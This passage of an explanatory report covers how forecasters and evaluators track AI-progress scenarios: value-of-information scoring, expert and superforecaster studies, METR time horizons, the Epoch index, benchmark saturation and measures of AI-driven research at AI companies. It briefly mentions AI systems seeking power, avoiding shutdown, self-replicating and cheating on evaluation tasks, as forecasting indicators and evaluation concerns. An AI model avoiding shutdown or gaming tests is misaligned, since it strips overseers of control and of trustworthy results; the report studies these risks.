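VOI = P(c) × D[P(U|c), P(U)] + P(not c) × D[P(U|not c), P(U)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no question it is:

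D[p, q] = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If the indicator has no bearing on U, the probabilities before and after are equal and the VOI is zero. The maximum is the VOI of learning the answer to U itself, which is equal to a person's present uncertainty about it:

maximum VOI = −P(U) log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) log(1 − P(U))

Someone who is already nearly certain about U has little left to learn, so McCaslin and colleagues divide each VOI by the maximum possible for that person. The result is the fraction of the person's uncertainty about U that the indicator is expected to remove. In the invented example, where U is rapid progress, the software projects score 25 percent and the spending figure scores 1 percent.

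Decision analysts define the value of information differently. Richard de Neufville, lecturing at MIT, calculates it as the expected value of the best decisions with a test result minus the expected value of the best decision without one. An indicator that changes people's beliefs without changing their plans therefore has no value. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) shows that Kullback–Leibler divergence matches the value of information in some decision problem, whereas the plain distance between the old and new probabilities does not match it in any. The institute's formula is therefore a sound measure of information, but a minister facing a particular decision may still need to rank the indicators in a different order.

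The measure also gives little weight to alarms, because it discounts unlikely events. An unlikely event may still be worth monitoring if doing so requires few resources and a late response would be disastrous. The institute has itself suggested looking for "red and green flags", very unlikely events that would greatly change one side's view.

### Questions from experts and questions from platforms

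McCaslin and colleagues used the measure to test whether interviews with experts produce better indicators than forecasting websites do. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. The interviews lasted about an hour. Interviewees first gave their probability of extinction from AI. They then named events that would greatly change that probability and had at least a 10 percent chance of happening, usually for three successive dates. They could win $1,000 if one of their ideas led to a top-rated question.

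A separate team turned the ideas into 75 questions with resolution rules and adjusted thresholds where an outcome would otherwise have been almost certain. For instance, an expert's worry about AI systems shutting people out of society became a question with five alternative tests. It resolves positively if, by 2030, AI systems freeze the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's population for over a year or keep at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The other tests concern movement, internet access, and housing or jobs.

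Eight superforecasters judged all 75 questions quickly, spending about a minute on each. The team then chose a smaller set, and the superforecasters had about 20 minutes for each question. They rated 13 of the new questions this way, along with ten popular questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

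Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Two popular questions, on AI-made films and on language models playing chess, scored 0.00 percent.

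Eleven experts worried about AI risk also rated some of the questions, with four to six answers per question. The table gives the average share of the maximum VOI for the superforecasters' top five questions and the experts' top two.

| Indicator | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 1 million people without any human intending it, and a panel finds the global response ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
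| AI systems shut many people out of finance, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that has sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible at low cost | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
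| Spending on AI computing is high, making AI safe looks very difficult, and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both highly capable across many subjects and reliably aligned with human aims | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The order is unreliable. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions in either group. The second question in the table ranks that high because of a single superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5 percent chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. That person's answers score 25 percent of the maximum VOI, while the other seven superforecasters average about 0.5 percent.

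The ninefold advantage does not depend entirely on that person. If that question had scored 0.5 percent, the interview questions for 2030 would average about 0.8 percent instead of 1.2, against roughly 0.1 percent for the popular ones. A more serious problem is that the same superforecasters' snap judgements had helped select the interview questions, while the team selected the others for their popularity. Forecasting sites also do not try to maximise this measure, and people often follow questions there because the events themselves interest them. The study therefore supports looking deliberately for informative questions, but it does not show how much of the benefit came from the interviews and how much from the selection afterwards.

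Even the best questions leave most of the uncertainty in place, since learning the answer to one would remove only 3.55 percent of it on average.

Seven of the superforecasters also judged every combination of four top questions, and their answers show how risky it is to multiply indicators. Individually, the four events would multiply the estimated risk by 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4 on average. The product is about 1,400, which would turn an average risk of 0.25 percent into an impossible 350 percent. When asked about all four events together, the superforecasters gave a multiplier of 10.7. Overlap between the events explains only part of the gap. The 13.4 is the average of one answer of 100 and seven answers close to 1. The superforecasters also judged the combinations months later, after two of them had raised their estimates of the risk.

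Some indicators moved the two groups' estimates in opposite directions. If no capable and aligned AI system existed by 2070, the experts would raise their estimate of extinction risk by half, but the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of such a system to mean that nobody had built highly capable AI. The indicator's diagnosticity therefore depended on what each person believed about how AI would develop.

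The same problem arises with "warning shots", accidents serious enough to alarm the public. They may show that AI is dangerous, but they may also prompt governments to act. Experts thought the risk of extinction would nearly double if AI systems shut people out of society. But in another study with many of the same participants, the Forecasting Research Institute found that a series of increasingly deadly or costly accidents would lower the concerned group's estimate of that risk, mostly because the group expected society to respond.

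### Why short-run indicators leave long-run disagreements standing

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. They looked for questions, usually resolving by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the research as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025).

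The median sceptic moved from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the median concerned participant from 25 to 20 percent, though many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they heard. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

The median pair of participants differed by 22.7 percentage points. One of the best short-term questions they found was expected to close about 1.2 points of that gap, or 5 percent, by 2030. The institute had hoped for more, but it pointed out that if one question could be expected to settle a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

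A person's forecast for a scenario today must equal the average of the forecasts they would make if an event happened and if it didn't, weighted by the probability they give each outcome. If two forecasters disagree about the scenario but give the event the same probability, any narrowing of the gap between them after one outcome is therefore balanced by a widening after the other, unless their forecasts switch order. The event can narrow the gap on average only if they also disagree about how likely it is.

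A sceptic with a low starting estimate must also think it very unlikely that any event will raise that estimate to the concerned group's level. Suppose a sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.12 percent to 20 percent if a certain event happened. The sceptic can give that event a probability of at most 0.6 percent, because 0.6 percent of 20 percent is already 0.12 percent.

Most measures of progress in AI capabilities, and the near-term economic effects of AI, turned out to be weak guides to whether the sceptics or the concerned group was right. Both groups thought it likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive fields; the median probability was 90 percent among sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned. One of the stronger indicators was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous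 abilities such as replicating without help and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations before they accepted theoretical arguments, while the concerned group would have been reassured by years of progress without such a finding.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. The median sceptic expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected it in 2045. The groups were closer on the probability of a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The median was 30 percent among sceptics and 40 percent among concerned participants. An indicator that resolves by 2030 can do little to distinguish between 2045 and 2450 if both groups expect similar events until then.

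Short-run indicators can still help track scenarios. The UK scenarios describe the world in 2030, and a test result in 2028 can strongly favour one over another even if it barely affects anyone's view of 2100. Several indicators together might close more than 5 percent of the gap, but the institute had not measured how strongly the indicators were correlated. It also left open how much to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 prove right.

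### What test results would imply

Several steps connect a test result to a change in society, and forecasters may agree about one step but not the next. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute presented hypothetical test results to eight people with experience in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They asked how likely a threefold acceleration of AI progress would be given each result, and how likely extreme effects on society would be if that acceleration occurred.

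The measure of progress was *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used for training with improvements in methods. If a later model uses twice the computing power, and its methods need half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. A threefold acceleration meant that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018.

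The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. If AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5 and 18 percent. The gap would shrink from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters' median would rise. If we treat each group's median as one person's forecast, the superforecasters' odds would increase by a factor of 2.5 and the experts' odds would barely change.

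METR concluded that seeing whether AI systems could compete on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement on this question. That holds only if they succeed. If they fail, the superforecasters' estimate should fall below 8 percent while the experts' stays near 20, so the gap would widen. (Medians need not follow this arithmetic exactly.)

By contrast, both groups thought they would learn little if AI scored above human level on RE-Bench, METR's set of day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected AI to reach the test's ceiling by 2027. Forecasters expect this result in almost every scenario, as with the spending figure in the invented example. One participant added that developers might train for the test, even unintentionally, and so raise scores without a broader gain in skill.

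The superforecasters and experts no longer agreed when METR asked about four extreme events, which included a halving or doubling of world energy consumption within one year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5 percent for each event, and the experts' was above 18 percent. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Their estimates rose by similar proportions, so the superforecasters' estimates stayed very low.

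The participants' written reasons suggest that they understood the assumption differently. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. The superforecasters were divided on that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme effects even if AGI arrived. With only 18 participants, and some forecasts orders of magnitude apart, a few different answers could change the medians substantially. Still, the pilot suggests that a test of AI researchers' work can inform people about the speed of AI progress without reducing their disagreement about its effects on society.

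### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

Many scenario planners would reject the analyst's starting figures of 30, 50 and 20 percent. They use the term *deep uncertainty* when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, which outcomes are possible or how likely they are. They argue that more data will not settle such a question because people disagree about what the data mean, as the superforecasters and experts did when they drew opposite conclusions from the absence of aligned AI.

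Molly, who works at Metaculus, ranks the social effects of emerging technologies as least predictable because experts disagree about their causes as well as their probabilities. She also cites work on climate policy by Petersen and Smith, who warn that a dominant unknown can sometimes prevent any robust statement of subjective probabilities.

The objection also has a technical form, which is that Bayes' rule divides 100 percent of the probability among the listed scenarios even if the real future isn't one of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an event has a probability of only 2, 3 and 4 percent under slow, moderate and rapid progress. If it happens, the analyst's probabilities for the three scenarios change from 30, 50 and 20 percent to 21, 52 and 28 percent. Nobody could tell from the new probabilities alone that the event was very unlikely under every scenario.

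If she had reserved 10 percent for "none of these", reduced the other probabilities in proportion, and given the event a 30 percent chance under "none of these", the probability of "none of these" would now be 53 percent. But the 30 percent is hard to justify, because she would have to say how likely an event is in a world she has not described. In practice, a reading that is improbable in every scenario is a reason to write new scenarios.

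The forecasters answer that planners make such judgements even when they leave out the numbers. Anyone who selects an indicator because it would signal one scenario rather than another has already assumed a likelihood ratio above 1. Writing down the ratio lets other people challenge it. Molly thinks conditional forecasts are more useful when people disagree about causes, because they show whether people differ about the probability of an event or about what would follow from it.

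Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to learn from it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring, which measures how well forecasters predict other forecasters' judgements, including judgements of how informative a question is. This gives quick feedback, but it can reward people for anticipating a shared mistake, so a good score does not show that the group is right.

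Scenarios require long-range, conditional forecasts, the kind with the least evidence of accuracy. McCaslin and colleagues note that most research on human forecasting covers periods of up to two years. They cite one study in which experts' 25-year forecasts were far less accurate than their short-term ones but still beat simple extrapolation on some kinds of question. There is little research on whether conditional forecasts are accurate, and some of the institute's own superforecasters initially gave answers that contradicted one another.

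Analysts can avoid part of the dispute by publishing likelihood ratios without priors. In the first example, an official who had started with 60, 35 and 5 percent would end with 17, 60 and 23 percent after the successful software projects. The analyst ended with 5, 46 and 49 percent. They still disagree about which scenario is most likely, but both multiplied the odds of rapid against slow progress by 16. A government that refuses to assign probabilities to its scenarios could publish this ratio, and readers could apply it to their own starting points. The ratio would still be a judgement, and people with different ideas about how AI develops might put it at 4 or 40.

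People who have probabilities for the scenarios may also be tempted to average over them. Suppose that yearly economic growth is 1 percent under slow progress, 3 percent under moderate progress and 15 percent under rapid progress. With the analyst's updated probabilities, expected growth is 8.8 percent. That figure might help to price a long-term investment, but growth isn't close to 8.8 percent in any of the three scenarios. A finance ministry that planned for it would greatly overestimate growth under slow or moderate progress and underestimate it under rapid progress.

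The same thing happens when researchers average over people. The eight superforecasters' average multiplier of 13.4 matches none of their answers, since one answered 100 and the rest stayed near 1. McCaslin and colleagues defend keeping such an answer in the average because one unusual opinion in a group of eight may represent a real faction in a larger population. But readers need the eight separate answers to see whether there is such a faction.

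## Measures of inputs, capability and research automation

Both indicators in the invented example have real counterparts. Spending on computing power is an input to AI development, and success on long software projects is a measure of capability. Newer measures track how much AI contributes to AI research, because the fastest scenarios depend on AI systems speeding up the development of their successors.

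### Computing power, electricity and money

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while a developer trains a model. An outsider can estimate it by multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

If 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second run at 40 percent of that peak for 90 days, they perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. At that rate, they would need 290 days to reach 10²⁷, the level at which the Centre for Future Generations counts an open-weight model as powerful.

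Companies rarely publish these numbers for closed models, so many estimates are missing and the others are rough. If an outsider overestimates the number of chips, the share of peak performance they reach and the training time by 50% each, the compute estimate will be about 3.4 times the true value. That error would put the estimate for the 90-day run above the threshold.

Electricity is easier to observe, because large data centres need permits, grid connections and cooling equipment. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) put Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, first among operating sites in September, at about 946 megawatts. Power capacity limits how many chips can run at a site, but it doesn't show how many are training a new model and how many are serving customers.

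Capital spending has the best public record, since listed companies must report it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), the four companies planned to spend 77 percent more in 2026 than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. But these budgets also cover warehouses and offices, and higher chip prices raise spending without adding computing power.

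Measures of inputs are most directly relevant to scenario conditions about what holds AI back, such as the limits on computing power in Slow Burn or the disrupted chip supply in Open Frontier. They are also leading indicators of capability, but a large training run can produce a weaker model than expected, and better methods can improve a model without more chips.

Inputs can also help explain a jump in capability. Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic tested in early 2026, seemed to be ahead of the trend. Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. If so, extending the trend through Mythos Preview would overestimate the capability of the next models.

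### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation calculates a time horizon:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For some tasks METR has to rely on estimates.
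2. An AI agent, which is a model combined with software that gives it tools, attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. Reviewers check for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve of the agent's success against the logarithm of task length.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is found in the same way.

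One way to write the curve is:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and k is the steepness of the curve. If k is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. Mythos Preview had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about four hours. A scenario tracker therefore has to specify the success rate as well as the task length.

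A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so an agent may succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's original tasks. Among tasks of similar length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

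To estimate when AI will reach a threshold, analysts usually extrapolate the horizon's doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a second version with more long tasks and gave three doubling times, depending on the starting year. The table applies each doubling time to the 12-hour horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

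| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Growth per year | Reaches a 160-hour working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 |

The UK government's middle capability trajectory describes AI that can do at least a month of work, so the choice of starting year for the fit alone moves the date of reaching that trajectory's lower limit by 13 months. A later start captures recent methods better but leaves fewer models to fit. The data have also changed since. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for the second version, and in March 2026 it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent values by up to a quarter.

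By then the tasks were becoming too easy. To locate the 50 percent point, METR needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for the model's 50 percent point ran from five to 66 hours. The apparent acceleration could therefore have been a statistical artefact. METR now warns that its values above 16 hours on that task set are unreliable, and in June it got three different readings for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

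METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, gives a horizon of about one working week for recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It also gives a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days), which is between the two faster trends in the table.

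Results were worse on tasks that require judgement. METR had AI models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### From test tasks to real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR compares AI with a very small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are contrived. METR had already listed several ways its tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task, no task requires coordinating with other agents, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to METR's use of a 50 percent success rate and its restriction to software tasks.

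METR accepts much of this. Its human testers have never seen the project, so it compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project would need less time.

Company data allow a rough comparison between METR's tasks and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Before calculating this, he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tasks are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

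Naam cites an estimate that familiarity with a project might account for a factor of up to ten. That would leave a three- to fourfold gap, which messier work could explain.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Developers test their models on different benchmarks, and old benchmarks become too easy to separate new models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale anyway, using results from 41 benchmarks. It relies on a statistical method from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. The formula that Epoch AI uses is:

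expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is the index value. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three at once from the whole set of results. If models X and Y have scores on an easy benchmark, and Y and Z have scores on a hard one, Y's two scores make it possible to compare X with Z.

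The scale is arbitrary, because shifting every C and D by ten would leave all expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 on its medium setting at 150, as *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. A value such as 160 means nothing by itself, but Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | ECI |
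|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | 167 |

The horizons come from Lee, except GPT-6 Astra's, which comes from Faisal, and the index values come from Epoch AI. From one row to the next, each doubling of the horizon goes with a gain of roughly 3.5 to 5 index points. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both measures rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers.

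The index is useful for conditions about the overall speed of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four capability metrics and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. By April 2026, three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

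A single number also hides differences between skills. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than chance on specialist science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. The index therefore can't show whether AI is capable enough for a particular job, and it has no natural threshold for human-level ability.

### Saturated benchmarks and test set-ups

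The ECI formula also shows why a benchmark measures progress poorly once it is *saturated*, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. On a test with a difficulty of 145 and an α of 0.2, a model that improves from 145 to 150 on the index raises its expected score from 50 to 73 percent. Improving from 165 to 170 raises it only from 98 to 99 percent, a difference that a few flawed questions could hide.

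FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, went from launch to saturation in 14 months. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best model scored about 5 percent when Epoch AI launched the test in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. Anyone who had chosen it in 2025 to track progress until 2030 would have needed a replacement by then.

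The two scores are also not quite comparable, because the first was on 50 problems and the second was on a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI published the corrected set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. A resolution rule that uses a benchmark therefore has to specify which edition.

Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software through which a model receives a task, uses tools and keeps track of earlier steps. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores on the same day for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare companies, and 99.9 percent with one that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

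The figure from the standard harness is fairer for comparing models, while the second figure is closer to what a company could achieve with its own product. If the threshold were 90 percent, the condition would have been met on 3 September under one figure and missed under the other.

The harness can even change how models rank. On ShellBench, a test of everyday digital chores, GPT-6 Astra did better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in one software environment and worse in another, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*. A condition such as "Chinese models have caught up with American ones" could therefore be met or not depending on the software testers choose.

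### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers use it to control something. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, an AI benchmark may track general ability well until developers try to raise their scores on it. They can raise them by building a better model, but training on tasks similar to the benchmark's often takes fewer resources.

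Benchmark scores can rise faster than ability on other work, even if nobody has seen the test. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, and benchmark designers also prefer such tasks. METR found that AI agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result and not only whether it passes automatic tests.

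A benchmark becomes less useful for telling scenarios apart when developers target it. In the invented example, success on the month-long projects was 16 times as probable under rapid progress as under slow progress. If developers trained for these projects, the probabilities might be 95 and 40 percent, and the ratio would fall to 2.4. Keeping the tasks private, as METR tries to do, slows this decline. Replacing them from time to time also helps, but each replacement interrupts the series.

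### The share of research that AI does

Capability measures reflect AI research only indirectly, so two companies have begun publishing measures of the research itself. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models lead under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at under 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August. It acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings.

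OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and set priorities. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave more detail in November. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 percent for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. These figures don't contradict the announcement, because an intern may ask for help. But OpenAI stated no success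 rate for the goal, so outsiders cannot independently determine when the company reached it.

A rising share of work done by AI need not make progress faster. Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, and its tasks must be done in sequence. If AI does 26 hours of that work instantly, the project still takes 74 hours, so it is only 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would mean eliminating half of the hours.

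AI's share of the work can also rise because the total amount of work grows. Researchers may ask agents for a hundred extra checks that nobody would have paid a person to do. If people keep doing their previous hundred tasks, AI's share rises from zero to half, but progress may hardly change.

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several economic models to estimate what this implied for a researcher's total output. In every model, coding agents alone more than doubled output if a line of code was still worth as much as before. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

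Doubling researchers' output would not necessarily double the pace of progress, because experiments also need computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable AI provides more research labour, which increases total research effort, which leads to more capable AI. If labour and computing power contributed equally to that effort, doubling labour alone would increase total effort by a factor of only about 1.4, the square root of two.

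### Outside checks on Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that is attributable to AI. This is closer to what the fast scenarios describe than the share of work done by AI would be, but it is harder to measure because it requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case about automated research in its February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusions. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample and question framing, and because earlier studies had shown that people judge AI's effect on their own work poorly.

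Four METR researchers then examined Anthropic from inside, working there for 11 weeks until the end of October with access to internal test scores, compute data and about 15 interviews. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, that version includes hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

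Since October 2025 this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but called that share very uncertain.

These numbers do not clearly show whether Anthropic has reached its threshold. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old pace. If AI accounts for 80 percent of that increase, AI alone would bring the pace to about 1.7. Even with that share fixed at 80 percent, the ends of the confidence interval put this figure at 1.4 and 2.4. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The blogger thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and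 describes the doubling as several months ahead of the scenario *AI 2027*.

Staff gave much higher figures in informal polls. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers very little weight because respondents had put little effort into them and because individual productivity is different from a company's overall speed.

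The estimate of 1.9 has weaknesses too. Anthropic's index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is hard to reconcile with METR's unless most of those inputs were something other than training compute, and outsiders can't check whether they were.

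Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what drove the acceleration could help others go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

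Some critics also doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that, under a separate arrangement from October, six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors and may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Anthropic still decides whether to grant that access.

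Public research projects allow a check that does not depend on a company's data. METR's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. AI is the better value only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 on each 1 percent gain in speed, most of it on ideas that failed.

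Six AI models each had up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The best two, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent. Both are older than the unreleased models behind Anthropic's recent figures, and the contest covers a single narrow problem that people had already optimised heavily. Repeating the trial with newer models would still show whether AI is becoming better value for research, without relying on a company's assessment of itself.

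A single doubling fits several scenarios. AI could speed up research once and then run into a shortage of computing power for experiments, or each improvement could make the next one come faster. Davidson thinks the doubling rules out the view that such a shortage would prevent any speed-up, but not the view that it could prevent further speed-up later. METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck within the next 12 months, though it was not confident in that assessment. Later readings of the same measure would favour a one-time gain if the pace stayed near twice the old rate, and the feedback loop if it rose to three or four times the old rate.

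## A worked case: the OECD's four trajectories to 2030

In February 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper that contributed to that year's International AI Safety Report. In it, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) attach two sets of numbers to each of four scenarios. One set scores AI on nine human abilities, and the other gives time horizons for seven kinds of task. The scenarios differ in how fast the best AI systems improve after 2025, and each has a historical analogue:

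- **Progress Stalls:** The best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. Passenger aircraft similarly stopped getting faster after about 1960.
- **Progress Slows:** AI handles well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. The analogue is antibiotics, where discoveries became rarer once researchers had found the easy ones.
- **Progress Continues:** AI handles many digital tasks that would take a professional about a month. The analogue is Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power roughly every two years.
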